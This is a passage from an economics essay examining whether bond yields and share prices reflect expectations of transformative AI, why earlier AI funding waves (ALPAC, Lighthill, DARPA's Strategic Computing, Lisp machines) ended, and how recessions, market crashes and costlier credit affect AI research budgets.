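If the model were right, actual rates would be even further from what a general belief in transformative AI implies. But with competition, households in the model start by saving about 80 percent of output, which Maresca admits is extreme. The high rates also depend on the assumption that only capital counts towards a household's claim. If loans to others counted too, they would carry the same claim, so lenders would need no extra compensation and the rush to save would push interest rates down.

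Maresca has since built a model with the opposite implication, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In that model, the safe interest rate can fall to nearly zero even as growth rises from 2 to 11 percent. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares (the equity premium) rises from 6 percent to more than 20 percent. Bond yields fall slightly at every maturity, the same direction as in Andrews and Farboodi's result. If this model is closer to the truth, low yields are not evidence that investors doubt transformative AI.

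### The rise in yields in 2026

Yields rose sharply in 2026. On 29 September the yield on 30-year US government bonds passed 5.61 percent, the highest level since 2002 (The Straits Times, *US 30-year treasury yield rises to highest level since 2002*). Under the interest-rate test, yields would rise like this if investors were starting to expect transformative AI, but several more ordinary causes would have the same effect.

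An ordinary bond yield has three parts: the real short-term rates that investors expect over the bond's life, the inflation they expect, and a premium for the risk of holding a long-term bond. Only the first part appears in the Ramsey rule. The possible causes of a change in yields should have different effects elsewhere in the economy.

| Cause of higher 30-year yields | What should happen alongside it |
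|---|---|
| Higher expected inflation | Ordinary yields rise by more than inflation-linked yields |
| Expected rate increases by the Federal Reserve | Two-year yields rise at least as much as 30-year yields |
| Worry about US public debt | US government yields rise compared with those of safe companies and other governments |
| Heavy borrowing by AI companies | Real yields rise most when companies sell large amounts of bonds |
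| Belief in transformative AI | Real yields rise most for the years after its expected arrival, long-run growth forecasts rise, and households save less |

Ritchie reports in *U.S. bond selloff drives 30-year yields to highest since 2007* that 30-year yields rose by 0.13 percentage points in the first half of August, while two-year yields fell by 0.12. Expected rate increases can't explain that divergence. Optimism about the current economy can't explain it either, because employers had just cut jobs and retail sales had dropped. Investors were worried about the national debt, persistent inflation and the large supply of new long-term bonds, including bonds companies were selling to pay for AI. A belief that growth would accelerate sharply in the 2030s could have produced the same divergence, but none of the market participants Ritchie cites mentioned such a belief.

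By late September the causes had shifted towards inflation. The war in the Middle East had raised oil prices, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to increase rates several times by the middle of 2027. Corporate borrowing also contributed, but the largest deal that week, Paramount Skydance's sale of about 32 billion dollars in bonds, was for a takeover unrelated to data centres. Strong business activity was another cause, and the closest of these explanations to faster growth.

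AI contributes to higher yields mainly through the money companies are spending on it. Halperin said in March that borrowing by companies such as Meta, which had just sold about $27 billion in bonds, was probably already raising interest rates. AI investment also raises inflation. Liberty Street Economics (2026), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports that demand from AI has pushed up prices over the past two years, notably for memory chips. A few companies that expect large profits can raise both interest rates and inflation even if most investors expect nothing unusual.

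The increase is also too small to reflect a confident belief in transformative AI. If investors expected inflation to average 2.5 percent over thirty years, a 5.61 percent yield would leave a real yield of about 3.1 percent. In the earlier example, that fits ordinary growth of around 2 percent, while certainty that growth would accelerate after ten years would require 8.3 percent. But a one-in-ten chance of acceleration would produce 3.3 percent, and the Ramsey rule is far too crude to distinguish such a chance from ordinary growth.

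### What share prices add

Chow and colleagues consider share prices harder to interpret than interest rates, even though AI companies would presumably profit from transformative AI. Extinction would make shares worthless, and faster growth raises both future profits and the rate at which investors discount them. Suppose $\theta$ is 2, $\rho$ is 1 percent, and dividends grow as fast as consumption. The stock market is then worth about 33 times its annual dividends if growth is 2 percent, but only 9 times if growth is 10 percent. If $\theta$ is 1, the two effects of faster growth cancel out.

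A company can still gain from AI at the expense of others, and its shares can rise without any lasting change in economic growth. A chipmaker's share price may double because investors expect data centres to keep ordering chips for five years. AI shares can therefore rise at the same time as the fall in bond yields that Andrews and Farboodi found.

Share prices are a better test of whether investors care about the pace of AI development. In a widely read essay in February 2026, Citrini imagined a near future in which AI had replaced so many office workers that consumer spending collapsed. The stock market fell at about the same time, and Halperin took this as a sign of how far ahead investors look. David Beckworth, his interviewer at the Mercatus Center, described the link between the essay and the fall as alleged.

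In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow development. A slowdown would delay AI revenue and reduce chip orders, so a drop in AI and chip shares on such news would be evidence that their prices depend on how fast investors expect AI to develop. A quick recovery would not be evidence against this, because investors may have decided that nobody will slow down. Neither movement would show that investors expect transformative AI, since a chipmaker would lose sales in a slowdown even if AI never became more than a useful office tool.

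### Why prices may not reflect the belief

Interest rates depend on the expectations of the investors who hold most of the money, while an AI lab needs only a few optimistic backers. The $122 billion that OpenAI raised in 2026 is about 0.4 percent of the $32 trillion market for US government bonds. Even if all of OpenAI's investors were sure that transformative AI was five years away, their view might barely affect bond yields. Belief in transformative AI could therefore affect AI funding even when yields are low.

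Anyone who thinks bond investors are wrong can bet against them, and such bets would normally correct the price. In the earlier example, a 30-year inflation-linked bond that makes a single payment at the end would lose 80 percent of its value if its yield rose from 3 to 8.3 percent. Someone who had sold it short (borrowed and sold it, to buy back later for less) would make a very large profit. They would only have to wait for other investors to start expecting transformative AI, not for it to arrive.

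An investor who shorts a long-term bond because they expect transformative AI might have to wait years for its yield to rise. If the yield first fell by one percentage point, the bond would gain 35 percent, and the short seller might run out of money or clients before being proved right. People who are confident about AI may also find it more attractive to buy shares in AI companies. Betting on extinction is harder, because nobody would be left to collect the winnings. The only way to gain is to borrow and spend the money beforehand, which leaves the borrower in debt if they survive. These obstacles make it plausible that bond prices underreact to the belief that transformative AI is near, but they don't show that the belief is correct.

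### A brake on the loop

The interest-rate theory implies that if most investors came to expect transformative AI, capital would become more expensive, including for AI companies. The belief would shorten the expected wait $T$ in the formula for the value of a distant prize, but it would also raise the cost of capital $r$. A constant profit of 1 trillion dollars a year would be worth 33 trillion on the day it starts if the interest rate is 3 percent, but only 9 trillion if it is 11 percent. The higher rate would reduce the value by less if profits grew with the economy.

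Higher interest rates would slow some AI spending more than the rest. In theory, short-term rates should barely change as long as growth stays ordinary until transformative AI arrives. In Maresca's 2025 model without competition for AI labour, the one-year rate is only about 3 percent, while the 30-year rate is 5.7 to 7.2 percent. Chips that pay for themselves within a few years would still be worth buying, but power plants and buildings that take decades to pay off would become much harder to finance. With competition for AI labour, lenders charge more but owners of capital accept lower returns, so a company could avoid some of the increase in financing costs by selling shares instead of bonds. Maresca's newer model reverses this, with interest rates on safe loans near zero and shareholders demanding a premium of more than 20 percent.

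This effect slows AI funding only once the belief that transformative AI is near becomes widespread. As long as most savers expect ordinary growth, they lend at ordinary interest rates, and the minority who expect transformative AI can borrow from them to build data centres.

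## Why did earlier waves of AI funding end?

Twice before, funding for AI and interest in it have boomed and then fallen sharply. Researchers call these slumps AI winters. The first boom began in the 1950s and ended in stages between 1966 and the mid-1970s. The second began in the early 1980s and ended around 1990. Governments paid for much of the research in both, so official records often give the reasons for the cuts.

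### Machine translation, 1954 to 1966

Machine translation, which US agencies wanted for reading Russian documents, was the first field to lose its funding. In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated a small set of selected sentences. The Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation then paid for about a decade of research, hoping for programs that could turn any Russian scientific text into usable English. *Automatic Language Processing and Computational Linguistics*, a chapter in the 1966 report by the government's advisers, put the total at about $20 million, more than the government spent on translation in a year. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, thinks US research on machine translation received closer to $12 or 13 million, because the $20 million includes computer equipment and loosely related linguistics.

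Those advisers were the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which the agencies had set up in 1964. They found that machine translations still needed human editors. Documents took 109 days to get through the Air Force's system, while outside human translators took at least 65. Readers needed about twice as long for unedited machine output as for a good human translation, so the committee calculated that human translation was cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers.

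ALPAC also concluded that the government had no need for the technology, writing that "there is no emergency in the field of translation." One government service had 4,000 translators under contract but used about 300 in an average month. The committee had decided at the outset to judge machine translation only by its practical benefits, though it recommended further support for using computers to study language. Hutchins criticises the committee for ignoring the needs of business, and for comparing general-purpose systems, some of them experimental, with the 1954 demonstration, which handled only a restricted set of sentences.

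Substantial US funding for machine translation stopped for about twenty years, but funders had begun to withdraw before ALPAC met. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962, and Georgetown received no funding after 1963. A few other projects continued after ALPAC's report, including one at the University of Texas that ran until 1975.

### Lighthill and the British cut

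In Britain, the Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI research, and it asked an outsider, the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill, for his opinion. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. His survey appeared with several replies in Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues' *Lighthill Report* (1973).

Lighthill found respectable progress in automating specific tasks and in computer models of the brain. He was much more critical of general-purpose robots, which were supposed to connect these two areas, and doubted that AI was a coherent field without them. Some scientists had written to him in 1972 that machines might have all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s and exceed human intelligence by 2000. He distrusted these predictions because earlier ones had failed.

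His main technical argument was about what he called the combinatorial explosion. Suppose a program has ten options at every step. It must then consider 100 sequences to look two steps ahead and 10 billion to look ten steps ahead, and a computer a thousand times faster can look only three steps further. Programs could avoid this by using detailed human knowledge of a narrow problem, as one program did to infer the structure of chemicals. But researchers had promised general methods, and this approach required a lot of human help with each new problem.

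John McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* points out that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field and cited no specific papers. McCarthy was one of AI's founders and had an obvious interest in its funding, but the criticism is fair. The survey was nevertheless very influential. British academics and the council lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. Some research continued, but there was no further attempt at a major programme until 1982.

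### The Pentagon asks for results

In the United States, most of the money for AI came from DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency (called ARPA until 1972), which had asked for few specific results in return. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a large computing project at MIT spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI with few stated objectives. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) quotes Allen Newell, an AI pioneer at Carnegie Mellon University, recalling, "Once we got the money, we did what we thought was right with it."

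In 1969, amid anger over the Vietnam War, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which restricted the Defense Department to research with a direct military use. Congress dropped the rule a year later, but the department continued to follow it. George Heilmeier, who became DARPA's director in 1975, then required every project to have milestones and a measure of success. Basic research fell from about 60 percent of the DARPA computing office's budget in the early 1970s to about 40 percent, while the total budget stagnated. The Lighthill report also helped prompt an American review, after which DARPA moved money out of robotics.

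The American cut was less severe than the word "winter" suggests. The National Research Council found that AI funding at the three main universities did not fall much in the early years of tighter control. The main thing researchers lost was the freedom to choose their own problems.

DARPA's speech-recognition programme shows how hard it was to tell whether a promise had been kept. In 1971 the agency committed 3 million dollars a year for five years and planned to continue for another five. The head of its computing office wanted a system that could understand 10,000 words spoken by anyone, but his advisers recommended 1,000 words from a limited number of speakers in a quiet room. Roland and Shiman write that the research missed its benchmarks. The National Research Council thinks the best system may have exceeded them, and attributes the dispute to tests that nobody had fully specified in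 advance. DARPA cancelled the second five years. A statistical method from the programme later led to Dragon Systems' dictation software, which achieved the original ambition about twenty years later than planned, recognising 23,000 words of continuous speech in 1997.

### Japan's Fifth Generation and the response

In October 1981, Japan's trade ministry announced a ten-year programme to build a "Fifth Generation" of computers with human-like intelligence. The United States led Japan in almost every area of computing, but Japanese firms had already challenged its car and electronics industries and were threatening to do the same in memory chips. Other governments soon responded. Britain included AI in its Alvey programme, the European Community started a programme called ESPRIT, and DARPA launched the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983. The Japanese project ended in 1992 without producing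 a machine that could reason like a person.

Roland and Shiman report that DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on Strategic Computing over ten years. Robert Kahn, who conceived it, wanted open-ended research whose goals would change as knowledge grew. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought Congress would pay only for military applications with a timetable. In the 1983 plan, DARPA therefore promised an assistant for pilots, a system for managing battles and an autonomous vehicle, and set dates for much of the hardware. Signal processors, for example, would go from at most 50 million operations a second to 1 billion in 1986 and 1 trillion in 1990. Most goals for AI itself, such as understanding 10,000 spoken words in an office, had no date.

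Some of the military applications worked. By 1987 the US Pacific Fleet had a system that did in 90 minutes the planning that usually took its staff 15 hours. An autonomous land vehicle became able to avoid obstacles that year, after delays, but the army had shown little interest in it. The programme never achieved its main goal, general machine intelligence.

More money might not have been enough for Strategic Computing to meet its goals. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, suggests that many of those goals were premature. One estimate in the book puts the human brain at $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations a second. The programme aimed for human-like abilities from a machine running $10^{10}$ instructions a second, 100 million times fewer. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary enormously, but most would leave a large gap.

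The programme also got less money than planned, as the table shows in millions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | Original plan | Available |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 95 | 68 |
| 1986 | 150 | 104 |
| 1987 | 150 | 102 |
| 1988 | 150 | 132 |

The shortfall in 1985 arose largely because some work moved to the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile-defence programme. That December, Reagan signed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which required automatic spending cuts to reduce the federal deficit. He exempted missile defence and military personnel, so the rest of the Defense Department had to absorb more of the cuts. DARPA's leaders also had other priorities, including an aircraft meant to fly into the stratosphere. The aircraft received 100 million dollars in 1987.

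These early cuts were not a judgement on AI. In 1986, the budget for new computer designs fell from nearly 40 million dollars to less than 25 million, while the AI budget fell only from 21.5 to 19.8 million. The cuts also made the promises harder to keep. Carnegie Mellon got one autonomous vehicle instead of five, and several military projects never received the faster computers they expected. Some insiders blamed the programme's failures on the lack of money. Others, according to *Strategic Computing Initiative*, blamed poor organisation and communication, and the difficulty of making the parts work together.

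A later cut did reflect doubts about AI. Jack Schwartz took over DARPA's computing office in November 1987. According to KubeDojo's *The Second AI Winter*, a secondary source, an agency review that year questioned whether AI methods would scale up. The same source reports that DARPA's funding for expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, rose from 3.6 million dollars in 1986 to 5.2 million in 1988 and then fell to 3 million. DARPA increasingly favoured high-performance computing for problems such as weather prediction.

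Total federal spending on AI research was still rising when these doubts emerged, from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, according to the National Research Council. Funding for basic research declined later and more slowly. DARPA's information sciences budget, which included basic AI research, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996.

### The Lisp-machine bust

Strategic Computing also attracted companies and venture investors. Several firms sold Lisp machines, expensive computers designed to run Lisp, the programming language many AI researchers used. Within a few years, general-purpose workstations from Sun Microsystems and others could do similar work for less, and the market for Lisp machines collapsed. Symbolics, one of the best-known makers, laid off staff in May 1988.

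Expert systems disappointed many customers too. McCarthy called them brittle because a small change in knowledge or working practice could make a program useless. But a 1997 review estimated that more than 12,000 were still in use and that the North American market was worth about $250 million a year. Investors in Lisp machines lost their money even though many businesses kept using the kind of software those machines were built for.

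### Which explanation fits

Each of the main cuts has a documented reason, and none of those reasons is a recession.

| Cut | Main reason given | Economy at the time |
|---|---|---|
| US machine translation, 1966 | Poor results and no shortage of translators | Growing |
| British AI, 1973 | Poor results in robotics and language | Growing when the report came out, in recession later that year |
| DARPA's basic research, 1970s | Pressure for military applications | Two recessions with growth between them |
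| Strategic Computing, 1986 | Federal deficit and other military priorities | Growing |
| DARPA's expert systems, from 1989 | Doubts about AI's prospects | Growing until July 1990 |

The strongest evidence that recessions ended AI funding comes from DARPA in the 1970s. After adjusting for inflation, the agency's funding fell steadily from 1970 to 1976, a period that included most of two US recessions. The recessions may have deepened the cuts, but funding also fell in the years of growth between them. In Britain, Lighthill had finished his survey more than a year before the recession began. In September 1982, near the end of a severe US recession, Kahn drafted a plan for what became Strategic Computing. Governments could evidently start an AI boom during a recession and end one while the economy was growing.

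The end of a perceived foreign threat doesn't explain the cuts well either. The Cold War was far from over in 1966, and Japan's project still had years to run when DARPA cut Strategic Computing. Fear of Japan helps explain why Strategic Computing was funded, and American officials may have stopped worrying about Japan before its project ended. But the 1983 plan had already replaced Japan with the Soviet Union as the main threat.

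The evidence best fits a combination of missed promises and changed priorities. Funders tolerated vague goals for years while money was plentiful, and began checking results when Congress or a new director had different priorities. How much a field lost then depended on what it had achieved. Under Heilmeier, Kahn's research on computer networks did well because the military could already use it, while AI projects without a clear use lost support. The 1986 cuts are the exception, since they reduced funding for new computer designs more than for AI.

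### What is different now

When DARPA provided most of the money for American AI research, a change of director could reshape the field. Today most of the money comes from companies, and there is far more of it. Adjusted for inflation, DARPA's ten years of spending on Strategic Computing would cover only two or three days of the hyperscalers' capital spending in 2025. No single official could end the current boom, but a few corporate boards could if they acted at the same time.

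AI companies also have far more customers now than in earlier waves. ALPAC had to estimate whether machine translation was worth its cost, and concluded that people could do the work better and more cheaply. The labs' fast-growing revenue suggests that many customers think current AI is worth its cost. That revenue would continue to pay for some research if investors lost faith.

But labs such as OpenAI still spend far more than they earn, and the investors who cover the difference could do what Heilmeier did and demand results by a certain date. Customers pay for models that are useful now. A company could serve them profitably while cutting the research meant to produce transformative AI, much as DARPA kept funding useful applications in the 1970s while it reduced basic research.

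The Lisp-machine bust is a warning for whoever pays for the data centres. Even if demand for AI keeps growing, cheaper chips or more efficient models could reduce the value of the equipment that companies have already bought. Those companies could then lose a lot of money and stop building.

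## Do recessions cut research budgets?

Recessions don't explain the main past cuts to government-funded AI research. But companies now pay for most AI research, and their research budgets follow the economy more closely than government budgets do.

Companies' research spending is procyclical, which means that it rises in booms and falls in recessions. In theory, companies should do more research in recessions, because a company that moves engineers from production to a new product gives up fewer sales when customers are buying little. Barlevy (2004), in *On the Timing of Innovation in Stochastic Schumpeterian Growth Models*, compared the growth of US companies' research and development spending with the growth of GDP. Before 1980, growth in research spending declined in nearly every recession. The link has been looser since then. In the early 1990s, for example, spending growth began to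 decline only after the recession had ended.

### Why companies with money still cut research

Barlevy found that research spending followed the economy more closely at listed companies with plenty of money than at listed companies as a whole. This was true both of companies with at least $50 million in cash and of those with a net worth of at least $150 million (both in 1996 dollars). If companies wanted to do more research in a slump but couldn't borrow for it, spending at these richer companies should have followed the economy less closely.

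*On the Cyclicality of Research and Development* (2007) argues that companies do less research in recessions because they hurry to profit from an idea before a rival improves on it. Suppose two-year booms alternate with two-year slumps, and a new product earns $50 million a year in a boom and $30 million in a slump. Developing it costs $100 million in a boom and $90 million in a slump. A company that can sell the product for four years earns $160 million whenever it launches, so it should develop the product in a slump and save $10 million.

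Now suppose the product has a 30 percent chance each year of being replaced by a rival's better version. The company can then expect to earn $110 million if it launches at the start of a boom, but only $93 million at the start of a slump. After costs, it makes $10 million from the boom launch and less than $3 million from the slump launch. Society would still prefer the cheaper research, because people keep the benefit of the idea when a rival builds on it.

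Rivalry between companies pushes research towards booms, but this effect has to be strong to outweigh the lower cost of research in a slump. In the standard version of Barlevy's model it isn't strong enough, and companies still do more research in slumps. They do more in booms only when he adds fixed costs, which make profits swing more than sales.

Fabrizio and Tsolmon (2014) tested the idea and found that research is more procyclical in industries where products go out of date quickly and patents give little protection. Van Giersbergen, van Garderen and Bun (2018) question the statistics behind both their conclusion and Barlevy's. Several other economists have found that total research spending rises and falls with GDP, so the pattern is fairly well established, but the reason for it is less certain. If Barlevy is right, AI research should be especially procyclical, because competitors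 can overtake a new model within months.

### Companies that need outside money

Credit still matters for companies with less cash. Berman, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *Credit constraints and the cyclicality of R&D investment: Evidence from France*, studied 13,000 French firms from 1994 to 2004, using records of missed payments to identify those short of credit. Firms without credit problems did more research in slumps, as the theory predicts, but as firms faced tighter credit, their research began to rise in booms and fall in slumps. This happened only in industries that rely heavily on outside finance or own few physical assets that a lender could seize. Among the firms with the least access to credit, research fell sharply in recessions and rose by less in upturns, so a series of booms and slumps would leave them doing less research overall.

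The French result is hard to reconcile with Barlevy's cash-rich American companies, which had little need to borrow and still cut back. The French study has the stronger design because it compares firms with and without credit problems, while Barlevy compares the average growth of a group of companies with GDP over a handful of recessions. But both explanations could be right if companies in fast-moving industries chase profits and poorer companies run out of money.

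Many young companies depend more on selling shares than on borrowing. *Financing Innovation and Growth* (Brown, Fazzari and Petersen, 2009) found that cash flow and money raised from new shares had significant effects on research at young US high-tech firms, but not at mature ones. The effects were large enough for changes in the supply of finance to explain most of the boom in US research in the 1990s. By the same logic, young firms would cut research sharply if investors stopped buying their shares.

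Recessions may also change what companies research. Anderson (2020), in *U.S. Businesses Invest $55 Billion in R&D Directed at New Business Areas*, reports that US companies spent $40 billion in 2008 on research into new business areas and product lines. In the following years they spent about $25 billion, and the share of their research budgets spent on such work fell from 12 percent to less than 8. By contrast, Manso, Balsmeier and Fleming (2019) found that innovation at listed companies shifted in recessions from work with quick profits towards exploration. The two studies measure different things, since a company can explore unfamiliar technologies without planning to enter a new business.

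### Venture capital in a downturn

Venture investors respond to recessions mainly by funding fewer new companies. *How Resilient is Venture-Backed Innovation* (Howell, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) found that in US recessions the number of early-stage deals falls by about 30 percent and the money invested in them by 39 percent, while the number of late-stage deals barely changes. Early in the Covid pandemic, weekly early-stage deals similarly fell by 34 percent in the four months after 4 March 2020, while late-stage deals held up much better.

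The quality of venture-backed inventions also falls in recessions. A patent from a venture-backed company is about 2.5 times as likely as other patents to be among the most-cited 1 percent in normal times, but only twice as likely in recessions. Late-stage companies show no decline. Companies that filed patents in both booms and recessions did not become less inventive either, so the drop probably comes from changes in which companies investors fund.

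Howell and colleagues think a shortage of money matters more in recessions than a shortage of good ideas for venture investors to fund. Companies that had raised money in the six months before a recession kept producing highly cited patents during it, although they faced the same economy as everyone else. Biotechnology's share of deals did not rise in recessions, even though demand for new medicines depends little on the economy. Investors also put a larger share of their money into companies they had already backed, apparently because they expected those companies to have trouble raising it elsewhere. In a later version of the study, *Cycles, Clusters, and VC-Backed Innovation*, they trace the swings in highly innovative work to early-stage investments in start-up hubs. Most of the leading American AI companies are in one such hub, the San Francisco Bay Area.

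Funding fewer companies would do little harm if the ones that missed out were bad. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, followed 12,285 US start-ups that received their first funding between 1985 and 2004. Those funded in a fairly quiet quarter (the 25th percentile by number of start-ups funded) had a 20 percent chance of going bankrupt, compared with 35 percent for those funded in a busy one (the 75th). But among start-ups that went public, those from the busy quarter were worth $54 million more on the day they listed. They also had more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often.

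This pattern suggests that investors take bigger risks in a boom, since companies that were merely worse would also have been worth less when they succeeded. But promising new technologies could have both attracted the money and made the start-ups riskier. To separate the effect of money from that of technology, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf looked at quarters in which venture investors had more to spend because institutions such as pension funds had earlier put money into private equity as a whole. They measured this by how much buyout funds, which buy established companies, had raised one to two years before. Start-ups funded with this extra money were also riskier, so having more money itself seems to lead investors to experiment more. This conclusion holds only if the institutions did not foresee which technologies start-ups would be working on two years later.

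The study does not show that the boom's bigger successes made up for its extra failures, so the boom was not obviously worthwhile. Only the more experienced investors seemed able to make money from riskier companies. *Short-Term America Revisited* argues that venture capital becomes much less effective when investors overfund a fashionable sector in a boom, and that many warnings about the harm from downturns are overstated. Losing five of ten start-ups that are building nearly the same AI product may barely slow progress. Losing the only one trying an unusual method could matter far more, and patent evidence suggests that investors avoid unusual work in a recession.

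### After 2001, 2008 and 2022

The 2001 recession was mild, but it came with a collapse in technology and telecom shares. US companies cut their research spending from $198.5 billion in 2001 to $190.8 billion in 2002 (Wolfe 2004, *Largest Single-Year Decline in U.S. Industrial R&D Expenditures Reported for 2002*). This 3.9 percent drop was the largest since the survey of company research spending began in 1953.

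The recession that began at the end of 2007 hurt research no more than the downturn after the crash in technology shares, although it was far worse for the economy. Companies' research spending fell about 3 percent, from $290.7 billion in 2008 to $282.4 billion in 2009. This fits the finding by Brown and colleagues that young technology firms depend on share sales. A crash in technology shares can evidently hurt research as much as a much deeper general recession, though two cases can't establish a rule.

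The United States had no official recession in 2022, but borrowing became much more expensive. The Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from near zero in March 2022 to more than 5 percent by the middle of 2023, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost about a third of its value in 2022. Investment in AI companies fell sharply and the hyperscalers' capital spending dipped, but total research spending by US companies kept growing.

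AI funding then recovered while interest rates were still high, and by 2025 it was well above its 2021 peak. The most likely reason is that ChatGPT had shown investors and executives what people would use AI for. Microsoft made its large investment in OpenAI in January 2023, before the funding slump was over. A sudden rise in expected returns can therefore outweigh a higher cost of capital. But the next downturn may not coincide with a product like ChatGPT, and in 2022 most of the businesses that would soon buy AI products were still growing. In an ordinary recession, AI companies could lose investors and customers at the same time.

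### Public research budgets

Governments can raise research spending in a recession because they can borrow when companies and investors spend less. The US stimulus law of February 2009 (ARRA) gave about $10 billion to the National Institutes of Health and $3 billion to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research in computing. SSTI's *U.S. R&D Spending Remained Steady Through Recession, With Help From ARRA* reports that total US research spending fell by only 0.6 percent in 2009, while GDP fell by 2.5 percent. Companies cut about $8 billion from their research spending, but the total fell by little more than $2 billion, so universities, government laboratories and others must have spent roughly $6 billion more.

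The federal government restrained its spending during the recovery. In 2011 Congress agreed to limits, and in 2013 automatic cuts took about 5 percent from the budget of the National Institutes of Health. Research spending as a whole grew again in 2010 and 2011 but more slowly than the economy, according to *National Patterns of R&D Resources*, a series from the US government's science statistics agency, NCSES. Researchers who had won stimulus grants thus had more trouble finding money just as companies were recovering.

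In recent years, too, politics has affected public science budgets more than the economy has. In 2025, when there was no recession, the Trump administration proposed cutting the NSF's budget by 57 percent for fiscal year 2026. Congress rejected most of the cut and approved $8.75 billion, about 3 percent less than the year before.

Even a generous stimulus would replace little of the lost private spending on AI. The $13 billion that the two agencies received in 2009 is worth roughly $20 billion today, or about 3 percent of what the hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026. A stimulus could help university researchers much more, because their work depends on grants and they need far less money.

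### Which AI funders are most exposed

Investors in new AI companies would probably cut back most in a recession. Berman and colleagues associate procyclical research with companies that need outside money and own little that a lender could seize, and young AI companies fit that description. Even a wealthy venture fund may refuse a first investment if it doubts that others will pay for the next round. A famous founder might still find backers, but a researcher with an unfamiliar method and no reputation would find it much harder.

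A recession's effect on large AI labs is harder to predict. They raise money in late-stage rounds, which held up well in past recessions, and a lab that has just completed a round can wait to raise more. Suppose OpenAI received all of the $122 billion it raised in 2026, and its losses started at $28 billion a year (four times its loss in the first quarter) and doubled annually. The money would last a little over two years, longer than any US recession since the 1930s. The lab would not have this protection if the recession began just before its next round was due.

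Most of the evidence on late-stage deals also comes from a time when the sums were far smaller. The Kenan Institute, a business research centre at the University of North Carolina, notes that mutual funds, hedge funds and sovereign wealth funds have put large amounts into mature private companies. Mutual funds and hedge funds also hold listed shares, so they may have less to invest in AI labs after the stock market falls. Late-stage funding could therefore hold up less well than it did in the recessions that Howell and colleagues studied.

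The hyperscalers are less exposed because they have large profits and can borrow easily. But the cash-rich companies in Barlevy's study also cut research, and data centres add fixed costs that make profits more sensitive to sales. Suppose a company has annual sales of $100 billion, annual fixed costs of $20 billion, and other costs of 20 cents per dollar of sales. If sales fall by 10 percent, its profit falls by 13 percent. If it builds data centres that raise its fixed costs to $50 billion, the same drop in sales lowers its profit by 27 percent. Meta and Alphabet are probably more exposed than Microsoft, because advertisers can cut spending within weeks, while many cloud customers have multi-year contracts.

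Governments are the funders least exposed to a recession, because it doesn't force them to cut research and they may respond by spending more. A fall in share prices would affect philanthropists more than a recession in which share prices held up.

### Recessions and automation

A recession that slows AI research could still speed up the use of AI. Barlevy cites studies which found that companies concentrate reorganisation, retraining and machine upgrades in periods of weak demand. These improvements can cost as much as research, but rivals can't build on them as they can on a new idea, so the company keeps the benefit and can make the change when it costs least. If installing an AI system disrupts work for a month, the company loses fewer sales when it has few orders.

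Hershbein and Kahn (2018) found a similar pattern after the 2007–09 recession. Employers in the US cities hit hardest raised the skill requirements in their job advertisements more than employers elsewhere, and companies that did so also invested more in computers. The higher requirements lasted for years after the recession, which suggests that companies had reorganised their work and were not just taking advantage of a large supply of applicants.

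The same could happen with AI if companies under pressure to cut costs replace staff with software. That would bring the labs revenue when investors were less willing to fund them. But companies short of cash also cancel software subscriptions, and high unemployment holds down wages, which makes replacing workers less profitable. Automating a job also takes management time that a struggling company may not have. Adoption is therefore most likely to speed up in a recession that reduces companies' orders but leaves them enough cash to pay for the new systems.

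## What would a market crash or costlier credit do to AI companies' budgets?

AI companies can lose funding even while the economy is growing, if share prices fall or lenders pull back. Both happened in late 2026. Between 6 October and 25 November, the Nasdaq-100, an index of large and mostly technology companies, fell by about 20 percent at its lowest point. Bond investors were demanding a return of almost 18 percent a year from CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips. Yet by early December no hyperscaler had announced a cut to its spending plans for 2027. Money reaches AI labs through several kinds of company, and a crash hurts some of them much sooner than others.

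### How the money reaches a training run

Most of the money starts as hyperscaler profits. A fall in a hyperscaler's share price takes no cash from the company, so its budget used to be fairly safe in a crash. But capital spending has now used up most of the spare cash. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' twelve-month free cash flow fell from $209 billion in the autumn of 2025 to $62 billion a year later. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reports that the four and Oracle together spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their most recent quarter. That was $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in, so about 14 percent of the spending had to come from reserves or outside investors.

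Shareholders can also press a company to spend less. The Business Times' *AI spending fears threaten to swamp Big Tech's strong earnings* (2026) reports that Meta's shares fell 6.1 percent in a day in October after the company raised its future spending commitments by $125 billion to $825 billion. Oracle's shares rose almost 11 percent when the company announced that it would limit outside financing, according to Mediafax's *„Cash is king” în cursa AI* (2026).

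Hyperscalers sell bonds to cover the gap. The same five companies sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and Goldman Sachs expects borrowing to grow by another $400 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Higher interest rates alone would hardly slow them. Two extra percentage points on $400 billion would cost $8 billion a year, less than 1 percent of the $1.16 trillion that Bank of America thinks hyperscalers could spend on capex in 2027.

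If nobody would lend to the hyperscalers, their budgets would shrink but not collapse. Bank of America's estimate implies that their capex would exceed their operating cash flow by $163 billion, and that they could spend about $1 trillion without borrowing, well above their 2026 spending. However, they also need cash for dividends and existing debts, and the estimate assumes that their customers keep paying.

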